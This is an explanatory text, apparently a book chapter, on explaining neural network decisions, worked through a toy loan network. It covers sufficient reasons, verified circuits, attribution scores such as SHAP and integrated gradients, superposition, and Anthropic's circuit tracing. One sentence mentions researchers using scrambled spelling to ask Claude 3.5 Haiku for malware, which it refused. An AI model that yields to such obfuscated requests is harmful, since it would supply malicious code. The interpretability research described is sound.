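Adding a fact about an applicant to an explanation can lower the share of matching customers the network refuses. Suppose the network refuses 70% of all customers, 40% of those with the applicant's income, 55% of those with the applicant's debt, and everyone who has both. The program starts with both facts. If the threshold is 60%, it can't remove either one, because the share would fall below the threshold. It returns both, although an explanation with no facts would have met the threshold.

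More generally, Bassan and colleagues show that finding such a minimal reason for a single applicant remains NP-hard, at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Their favorable result is therefore useful mainly to auditors. It also covers only the customers in the records, so it does not show how the network would treat a group that never applied.

### Networks that are easier to explain

A developer can also choose a type of network that makes explanations easier to compute. In a neural additive model, each input has its own small network, and the score is the sum of their outputs plus a constant. The loan network is not of this type, because h1 combines income and debt.

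*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find smallest sufficient reasons. The method needs a verifier, a program that can prove that no input in a given range produces a certain output. For each input, the verifier works out how far the score could move towards the opposite decision if only that input changed, within a set distance of its actual value. The software then sorts the inputs by this number, largest first. Because the effects add up, it only has to find how many inputs to fix from the top of the list, which it does by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. For 20 inputs, this takes about five checks of the whole model instead of up to a million.

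On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the resulting explanations contained 5.6 facts on average. An older method, which removes facts one by one until no single remaining fact can be removed, left 15.6 or 9.5 facts, depending on the order in which it tried them. The new method took about five minutes per explanation, which was slower than the older method, but it was faster on the other two datasets in the comparison.

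Bassan and colleagues also tried a shortcut that tests 1,000 evenly spaced values instead of using the verifier. On the same dataset, it took seven seconds and produced explanations with only 3.0 facts. An applicant would probably prefer these, but the verifier could confirm only about a quarter of them as sufficient. The samples can miss a narrow dip in one of the curves where the decision changes.

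An additive structure alone doesn't guarantee that explanations are easy to compute. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty depends on which values the inputs can take. If each input comes from a short list of values, such as income brackets, finding the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason is fast. If inputs can be any number in a range and the parts are neural networks, finding the smallest change is NP-complete, and even checking a sufficient reason is at least coNP-hard. The computation becomes fast again if the parts are splines, which are curves pieced together from simple polynomials. The verifier in the previous method still has to solve these hard problems, but it solves most of them on small networks with a single input each, where they are manageable.

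A bank that wants to explain its decisions could therefore ask for income brackets instead of exact amounts, though its scores might become less accurate.

### Guarantees for circuits

Researchers who study the inside of networks have a similar problem with circuits, the parts of a network they believe carry out a particular task. They usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking on some examples whether the output stays about the same.

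In the loan network, we could propose that h2 alone explains the refusal and set h1 to zero. The applicant's score changes from −2 to −3, so the circuit passes if we allow a difference of one point. But for a similar applicant with an income of $45,000 and debts of $25,000, the full network gives a score of 0 and approves the loan, while the circuit gives −2 and refuses it.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to rule out such cases. They feed the same input to the circuit and the full network, and the verifier proves that the two outputs stay close for every input within a set distance of the examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, circuits found by testing examples passed this stricter check only 19% of the time. Circuits found with the verifier always passed and were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 nodes instead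 of 12.6. Each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for circuits found by testing examples.

A circuit should also contain nothing unnecessary, which Hadad and colleagues define in four ways. In their example, two parts cancel each other out. Removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so a program that tests one part at a time would not discover that both can go. The weakest definition, which they take from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), requires only that at least one part of the circuit be indispensable. For a network with 1,000 parts, finding such a circuit takes about ten checks, while making sure that no single part can be removed may take on the order of a million.

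The strictest definition requires that no smaller circuit meets the criteria. Checking every possible circuit soon becomes impractical, since even the 32 ReLU nodes of the 4-16-16-1 network allow 4.3 billion of them. Hadad and colleagues have a quicker method that sometimes finds the smallest circuit and otherwise gives a lower limit on its size. All their experiments use small image networks because current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

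## Scores that say how much each input mattered

An exact explanation of one decision by the 4-16-16-1 network could contain over 30 inequalities. A much shorter alternative is to give each input an attribution score, a single number that measures how much the input contributed to one output. The refused applicant would get two numbers, one for income and one for debt. Each number is positive if the input raised the output and negative if the input lowered it.

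Each input's contribution to a linear score such as x1 − 2·x2 is easy to calculate. The applicant's income of 4 adds 4 points, and the debts of 3 subtract 6. The loan network has no fixed coefficients, so someone has to decide what "contributed" means. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions, and three of the best known produce three different explanations for the applicant.

### Slope times input

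Gradient × input treats the slopes at the applicant's own figures as if they were coefficients:

score for input i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) credits this formula to a 2016 article by Shrikumar and colleagues. Backpropagation gave a slope of 1 for income and −3 for debt, so the scores are:

- income: 4 × 1 = +4
- debt: 3 × (−3) = −9

The gradient × input scores add up to −5, although the network's output is −2. Near this applicant's inputs, the network computes x1 − 3·x2 + 3, and the scores include the first two terms but not the constant. In effect, they subtract three points for every $10,000 of debt, but for someone with this income, the first $20,000 lowers the output by only one point per $10,000.

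The method can also miss an input that accounts for the whole difference between two outputs. A person with an income of $20,000 and debts of $30,000 scores −3. The colleague differs only in income, which is $70,000, and scores 1. But h1 is off for the poorer person, so the slope for income is 0 and so is its attribution score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, count this as a basic failure and require that if two inputs differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero score.

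In deep networks, the slopes can also be very noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2021), Samek, Montavon and colleagues fed an image network consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The slopes changed much faster from frame to frame than the network's output for "barbell" did.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix the problem of flat regions. The user first chooses a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of whatever the method should explain. The software then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the slopes on the way:

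IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α·(x − b)) dα

The integral is the average slope for input i as α goes from 0 to 1. With a baseline of no income and no debts, the path consists of the points (4α, 3α). Income exceeds debt along the whole path, so h1 is always on. The node h2 switches on when debt reaches 2, two thirds of the way along.

- income: the slope is 1 throughout, so the score is 4 × 1 = +4
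- debt: the slope is −1 for two thirds of the path and −3 for the last third, which averages −5/3, so the score is 3 × (−5/3) = −5

The two scores add up to −1, which is exactly the difference between the network's output for the applicant (−2) and its output for the baseline (−1). Integrated gradients have this property, called completeness, in every ReLU network. In larger networks, the software approximates the average, which takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

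### Adding one fact at a time

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods. The method starts at the baseline, replaces its facts with the applicant's one by one, and credits each fact with the change it causes in the model's output. Because this change can depend on the order of replacement, the method averages over all orders.

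| Order | Network's score at each step | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | −1, 3, −2 | +4 | −5 |
| Debt first | −1, −3, −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Average | | +2.5 | −3.5 |

These scores also add up to −1. The general formula for n inputs is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that already have the applicant's values, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the network's output at that stage. The sum runs over every set that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the loan network, it is 1/2 for both possible sets.

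Lundberg and Lee show that once v is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Missing inputs must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that an input's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, that input's score must not decrease.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, since even 20 inputs have over a million subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing the exact values is NP-hard in general. Software therefore usually tries only a sample of the subsets.

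### One function, different questions

All three methods describe the loan network correctly. They use the same function and the same applicant, but each measures something different.

| Method | Income | Debt | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | +4 | −9 | What would each input contribute if the applicant's slopes held everywhere? |
| Integrated gradients | +4 | −5 | If income and debt grew in step from zero, how much would the score change through each? |
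| Shapley values | +2.5 | −3.5 | How much does the score change on average when one fact takes the applicant's value? |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ here because Shapley values include the case where debt is added before income, which creates an imaginary person with no income and debts of $30,000. Because h1 is off for this person, the debts lower the score by only 2 points, and adding the applicant's income then raises it by only 1. Integrated gradients follow a straight path from the baseline that never goes near such a case. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these mixtures of baseline and applicant values can distort Shapley values, since the training data may have contained nothing like them.

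Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example in which neither answer is clearly better. Suppose someone has one left glove and three right gloves, which make one pair. With no gloves as the baseline, integrated gradients give the left glove all the credit, because left gloves limit the number of pairs. Shapley values split the credit equally between the left glove and the right gloves as a group, because a pair needs both kinds. They call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

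For a linear model, all three methods give each input the same score if they use the same baseline. That score is the input's coefficient times its difference from the baseline. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this to check its software. The methods' scores diverge once the model contains ReLUs.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline can matter more than the method. If the baseline is the applicant's neighbour, who has the same income but debts of $20,000, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 0 for income and −3 for debt. If the baseline is the colleague, both methods give −3 for income and 0 for debt. A baseline is therefore a precise way to state the foil, the unspoken alternative in a "why" question.

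Now suppose the bank uses a typical approved customer as the baseline, with an income of $60,000, debts of $10,000 and a score of 4. Both methods then give −2 for income and −4 for debt. Income now counts against the applicant, though it counted in their favour with the empty baseline. Both results are correct, because $40,000 is more than nothing and less than $60,000. Telling the applicant "your income lowered your score" is therefore incomplete unless the bank also explains whom it compared them with.

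Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. But many baselines meet this condition, and a black image may not represent the absence of information if dark pixels mean something. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a paper on flood detection from radar images, points out that different baselines can serve different scientific questions.

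SHAP usually compares the applicant with a set of records instead of one baseline, so there is more than one way to fill in the missing facts. Suppose a network's score equals the income, and the form also asks about car ownership, which the network ignores. Half of the bank's customers own a car and have an income of 6, and the other half have no car and an income of 2. The average score is 4, and a car owner scores 6.

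One option is to fill in missing facts from the records at random, ignoring what is already known. Knowing about the car then doesn't change the expected score, so the car gets 0 and income gets +2. The other option is to use only records that match the known facts. Knowing about the car now raises the expected score from 4 to 6, so the car and income get +1 each. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two options always agree only if the inputs are independent. The second option reflects what someone could predict from a fact, but an applicant might easily think it means the network used that fact.

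*The Explanation Game* (2025) reports cases in which exact SHAP scores give the most importance to inputs that are irrelevant to the prediction and none to critical ones. It attributes this to the usual choice of v, not to Shapley's formula, and proposes a different v. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a similar case with a continuous function of two inputs, so sampling errors and model size can't be the cause.

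### Scores from scrambled networks

For images, software usually displays the scores as a heat map, which can look convincing without revealing anything about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways.

The first test replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. A method that explains what the network learned should then produce a very different map. The plain gradient did, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map even when all the parameters were random.

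The second test used new networks, trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of those labels. These networks could do no better than guess on new images. The maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted much of a handwritten digit, so an observer could have taken them for sensible explanations.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients had mixed results. In the first test, the signs of their scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the last layers were random. But the outline of a bird in one photo remained visible long after that, because both methods multiply by the input. Whatever the network, gradient × input gives a score of 0 to the debt of an applicant without debts and to every black pixel around a white digit. Adebayo and colleagues found that even an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces maps that look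 much like some of these explanations.

Later work has made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects and trained different networks to classify different objects. Guided backpropagation passed under these conditions because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that some similarity measures stay misleadingly high because the image's structure survives the scrambling.

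Researchers still use the test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one new method ranked the pixels almost identically after the last three layers of an image network had been randomised. In *GeoXplain* (2026), the scores for a weather model collapsed, as they should, once its whole network was randomised. *GeoXplain* describes passing as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that only printed a few of the network's weights would pass without explaining anything.

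### Choosing between scores that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. By that standard, the three explanations of the loan refusal agree, because in all of them debt counts most and lowers the score while income raises it. One participant had seen a more serious conflict, in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

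The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Besides the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, they used:

- KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of sets
- LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input

One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that inputs one method ranked high, the other tended to rank low. The methods generally disagreed more for 1,000 loan applicants with 20 facts each. For news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

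Some methods did agree closely, however. Gradient × input and integrated gradients consistently agreed well on the defendants. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of photos. But when integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, their correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 practitioners and academics pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was in the pair, but chose gradient × input only 7% of the time. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had better theory, was newer, or gave a result that matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, half followed personal rules of thumb and another 36% had no way to resolve them.

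A developer who chooses the explanation that looks right will tend to miss it when a network relies on something unexpected. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, since the methods measure different things. Much of the disagreement is therefore to be expected, just as a car's speed differs from the distance it has covered. The methods may not be in error, but that doesn't help people who pick one without knowing what it measures.

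Even a single method can give unstable results. Suppose the form asks for both monthly and annual income. One network may rely on the first and another, equally accurate, on the second. If the bank retrains and gets the other network, a faithful ranking of the inputs changes too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated like this, no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable, and reports that the top input changes in 68% of 77 public datasets. It does not consider this a fault of SHAP, which correctly describes each network it is applied to.

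### What a score does not predict

People often take a positive score for income to mean that more income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show why this doesn't follow. Suppose two networks use only income, x:

- network A computes x
- network B computes 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 3)

Both networks output 0 for an income of 0 and 4 for an income of 4. Because the scores must add up to the change in output from the baseline, every complete method gives income a score of +4 in both networks. But when income increases to 5, A's output rises to 5 while B's falls to 2.

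Their main theorem generalises this to complete methods that are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. In a moderately rich class of networks, any attribution score for an input can occur together with any response of the output to small changes in that input. So someone who sees only the score cannot tell, for instance, whether the output rises or falls with income. In the worst case, any rule for guessing the direction from the score is no better than a coin flip.

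Networks A and B were built to show the problem, and trained networks might not have it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and computed scores for 20 examples per dataset. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to test whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the answers about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

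These results are discouraging for anyone who wants advice from a score, but both tasks concern small changes around one example. Integrated gradients and SHAP describe the whole distance from the baseline, so their poor performance is not surprising. The gradient is the right score for a tiny change. For a larger one, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the network on changed inputs, although this can take many runs. In their example, which assumes that the output can't change too steeply, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect sensitivity to ten pixels over 90% of the time. The bank needs only one run to find out whether paying off $5,000 would be enough.

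*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. It shows that when a group of inputs works together, scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, and that group scores can succeed. In the glove example, giving the pair one score would avoid dividing the credit.

### What scores are good for

The strongest case for attribution scores is that they can expose a model that relies on the wrong input. Samek and colleagues give the example of medical images with artefacts that are unrelated to the disease but happen to accompany it in the training data. A network may learn to recognise the artefact and still do well on test images that contain it. If the scores highlight the artefact, a developer can investigate before anyone uses the network on patients. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want to abandon explanations produced after training as a way to win users'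 trust, accept that the tools are useful for debugging.

Shapley values with a fixed baseline can show that a network uses an input. If postcode gets a score other than zero, then at some step the network's output changed when only the postcode changed, so the network uses postcode for at least some combination of facts. A score of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores an input. For the person with an income of $20,000 and debts of $30,000, integrated gradients from the empty baseline give income a score of 0, because h1 is off along the whole path. But another $20,000 of income would raise the network's output from −3 to −2. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for treating Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

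Scores can therefore help an auditor find a suspicious input, but they can't clear an input of suspicion. If the bank uses the neighbour as the baseline, they can also explain why the applicant was refused when the neighbour was not. They don't show the applicant what to change. The Shapley value of −3.5 for debt doesn't show that paying off about $6,700 would be enough for approval, and paying off all the debt would raise the applicant's score by 5 points, not 3.5. Attribution scores also don't show whether the refusal was a mistake, because they can be computed for wrong decisions too.

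Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report scores, because every method makes assumptions. A bank could apply the same principle in one sentence: "Compared with a typical approved customer, your income lowered your score by 2 points and your debts by 4." Converting the scores to percentages would remove most of this information. *AGOP-IxG*, for example, drops the signs of the scores and rescales them to add up to 1 to compare methods. With the empty baseline, integrated gradients would then give income 44% and debt 56%, and the applicant could not tell that income had counted in their favour.

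Even a well-labelled score is useful only if the input means something to the reader. Samek and colleagues mention a network that predicts the strength of concrete. Anyone can understand a score for "cement", but perhaps not one for "blast furnace slag". With images, everyone has the same problem as the pathologist with the heat map, because an attribution map shows which parts of the image affected the output but not what the model detected there (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025).

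## Giving the internal parts a meaning

To learn what a network detected in an image, researchers have to look at the nodes between the input and the output. According to *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, the inputs and outputs are typically the only parts of a black-box model with an obvious meaning, which is why so many explanation methods deal only with those parts.

The same article defines an interpretation as a partial mapping from the parts of a model to human concepts, like a dictionary with some entries missing. An entry can give the meaning of a variable, such as "brightness", or of its values, such as 0 for "dark" and 1 for "bright". In the loan network, the entry for h2 is "debt above $20,000", and a value of 1 means $10,000 above that threshold. After the training step worked out earlier, this entry would be only roughly true.

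### Properties spread over several nodes

Some nodes in large networks have roles that are easy to name. Two groups inspected text-processing networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 and found single nodes that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks. But a network can also spread one concept over several nodes, an arrangement called a distributed representation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 1986.

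Suppose a bank's form asks for one of six employment statuses, and a layer of four nodes represents the answer like this:

| Status | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Employee | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-employed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Homemaker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unemployed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Retired | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who tests the network on a few students might label node 1 "student", but the node also responds to employees and the self-employed. Researchers call such a node polysemantic. The network can still separate students from the other groups, because a node in the next layer that computes ReLU(node 1 + node 2 − 1) outputs 1 for students and 0 for everyone else.

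The layer represents six properties with only four nodes. Having more properties than nodes is called superposition. With one pair of nodes per property, 1,000 nodes could represent 499,500 properties. But properties interfere with each other if several apply at once. For example, a retired person who has gone back to university turns on all four nodes, so the next layer detects all six statuses. The code therefore works well only if few properties apply at the same time, which is plausible for a language model because most of the things it has learned about are irrelevant to the sentence it is processing.

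In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the mismatch between nodes and concepts a major obstacle to understanding language models. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, consider superposition one likely reason for polysemantic nodes. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list it as one. If it is right, labelling nodes one by one can't work. Looking at pairs or larger sets of nodes would not be enough either, because a property could be any pattern of activations, such as 0.3 in one node together with −0.8 in another.

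### A checked claim for every part and every combination

Merry and colleagues propose a test for whether someone can explain a whole model and not just one of its outputs. The explainer divides the computational graph into parts and annotates each with a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim. The claim and the evidence can be written in different terms for different readers. In their example, a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce stage fright by slowing a racing heart, while a pharmacologist can check the trials behind this claim.

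The evidence for a claim about what a part means can be a mathematical derivation, which proves the claim for every input, or an experiment, such as removing the part and observing what changes. An experiment shows only that the claim fits the inputs tested, but it may be the only option for a part with a complicated formula.

The test has two main requirements. Every node must belong to a part with a valid annotation, which Merry and colleagues call structural coverage. Every combination of parts also needs an annotation, which they call compositional coverage. For example, one part of a medical model might compute a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure. A reader who knows what each part computes still doesn't know whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks.

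The loan network passes with three claims that follow from its formulas: what h1 stands for, what h2 stands for, and how the score combines them.

Merry and colleagues also applied the test to PREDICT, the New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke. They wrote 12 claims about single risk factors, for example that each year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8%. Another four claims combine the factors into groups such as demographics and treatment, and a final claim combines the groups. They drafted the annotations with generative AI and checked them by hand. The result is for academics who know predictive models, so a patient would need a different version.

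A regression with five variables is easy to explain, because a reader can understand five coefficients and how their effects add together. In a regression with 10,000 terms, each coefficient is just as easy to explain, but the combination is not. It could help to sort the variables into meaningful groups, such as laboratory values, medications and habits, so that someone can explain each group and then how the groups combine. But such groups may not exist if a program generated the variables.

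Merry and colleagues say that the large regression fails on compositional coverage, but they concede that "all 10,000 effects add up" is formally a valid annotation. They reject that annotation because it doesn't meet their more general definition of an explanation. So the formal test isn't enough to decide the case, and someone still has to ask the readers.

### What 2^336 subgraphs do and don't prove

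Merry and colleagues' example of a failure is a 4-16-16-1 network in which every node connects to every node in the next layer. Any set of its 336 connections could in principle be a meaningful part, which gives 2^336 candidates, or about 1.4 × 10^101. They conclude that finding the meaningful ones is intractable.

The number of candidates alone doesn't show that the search is intractable. A regression with 336 variables also has 336 connections, and so as many candidates, yet its parts are obvious, one for each coefficient. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, but anyone can sort one in a few minutes. A search is hard only if no method can skip nearly all of the candidates, and proving that takes an argument like those Barceló and colleagues give for ReLU networks. Merry and colleagues admit that they use "tractable" loosely. They also present their test as sufficient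 but not necessary, so a model that nobody has managed to annotate might still be explainable.

Their better argument is that the architecture of a fully connected network doesn't show where one part ends and another begins. In a sparse network, a node might connect to only three of the 16 nodes in the next layer, and such gaps suggest where the boundaries are. A fully connected network has no gaps. Superposition makes the problem worse, because a set of connections between polysemantic nodes may not correspond to any single concept. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train new nodes instead of searching for parts among the existing ones.

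### Training features that people can read

In circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues try to build circuits from features, which are patterns of activations that each stand for one property. They applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

To obtain the features, they train an additional network called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the small networks that process each token's list of numbers after the attention steps. The transcoder gets the same inputs and has to reproduce their outputs, but it has far more nodes, and these nodes are the features. A feature reads its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

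loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error measures how far the imitation is from the original outputs. The sparsity penalty grows with the number and strength of the active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the employment example, an ideal transcoder would have six features, one for each status, and only one would be active for most applicants. Six numbers with five zeros are easier to read than four numbers in which every status shares its nodes with others.

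The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active for an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active for an average token, and an error of 21.7%. Training a transcoder also takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI.

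Nobody specifies in advance what the features should mean. Training rewards features for being accurate and rarely active, and researchers hope such features will also make sense to people. They then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely.

### From the replacement model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues next replace the small networks with the features, leave the attention steps unchanged, and call the result a replacement model. The replacement for the research model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test used only passages where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy guesses did not inflate the result. Since the model chooses from a large vocabulary, 50% is far better than chance. But a replacement that gives a different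 answer half the time isn't reliable enough to explain a particular answer.

For each prompt they study, they therefore correct the replacement model. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the original output and the features' output as a fixed error term. They also freeze two sets of values from the original run: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, and the numbers by which the model rescales its lists. The corrected model then produces exactly the same output as the original for this prompt.

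The corrections guarantee this agreement, so it is not evidence of how the original works. For example, adding an error term of 1 to the linear score x1 − 2·x2 would make it agree with the loan network for the applicant's neighbour. The calculation would still differ from the network's, and the same correction would be wrong for the applicant.

With the attention patterns frozen, a feature's total, before its activation function, is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. The attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

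A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct connections between the two. In the loan network, the applicant's score would have an edge of 1 × 1 = 1 from h1 and one of 1 × (−2) = −2 from h2. The graph for a language model contains the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Each graph covers one prompt and the choice of one token.

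Such a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program ranks the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and removes the weakest. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much the smaller graph leaves out with a completeness score, the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from parts still visible in the graph rather than from errors or removed nodes. For one prompt, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

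People do the last step, which is grouping related features. In one example, the research model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers combine the three features into one group, called a supernode. The simplified graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its first letter in the right position, and from there to features for "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

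### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so any inference from it about the original model is a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues tested such hypotheses by changing a feature's activation in the original model and observing the effects. When they suppressed the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics", the features for "say DA" also weakened, as they had predicted from the graph.

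They also tested this more systematically by removing features one at a time, covering every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs capture something about the original model.

However, some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers again keep the attention patterns frozen, so one feature's direct effect on the next is nearly certain to appear. Only effects that pass through further features really test the graph. For the examples they present, Ameisen and colleagues also try several ranges of layers and choose the one with the largest effect. They often have to push a feature's activation well below zero before the output changes. When they make the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the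 effects are similar one layer later but very different after several layers. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

The Anthropic team found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and its published examples come from that quarter. It also says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short, simple prompts, and that each prompt takes a few hours of work.

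### What a graph can miss

Attention causes some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The graph shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not show how the model located the name after the previous "Aunt", because this happens in the attention patterns, which the method treats as given. Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

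Error terms can also hide the calculation. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

Another problem is that the graphs show only active features. In the loan network, the neighbour with debts of $20,000 got the loan partly because h2 stayed off, but a graph of that approval would show only h1. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about something familiar. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They can add inactive features to a graph, but first they have to guess which of the millions might matter.

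The features may also be narrower than the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Features seemed even more specific in larger transcoders. A researcher can make the graph readable by grouping several features under the label "say 'during'", but the concept then comes as much from the researcher as from the transcoder.

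### Automatic labels

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone produce attribution graphs for several open models, so the bottleneck became the human labour of reading them. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) say that a graph for a short factual prompt to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has 600 to 5,000 features. They cite a report that an experienced person needs about two hours to read such a graph.

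Their program groups features by how they respond to several related prompts. For example, one feature responds to "is" at the end of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In other sentences, it responds to "is", "the" or "as", whichever comes just before "capital", so the program labels it "Say (capital)" instead of treating it as a feature for the word "is".

The graph for the Dallas prompt contained 1,182 features. The program put 458 of them into eight groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "Say (Austin)", and left the rest out of the simplified graph. A published graph that people had labelled by hand used 21 features in five groups. The program's graph scored 0.83 for completeness and the handmade one scored 0.70, but the program's graph could be expected to score higher because it used over 20 times as many features.

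Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by trying to change the model's answer. They suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, to make the model name the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. Success varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names. The 72.8% is a best case, because the program could try different combinations of groups and different strengths for each pair, and one success was enough. But the program also tried a similar range of strengths for the random features, so the labels clearly carry some information.

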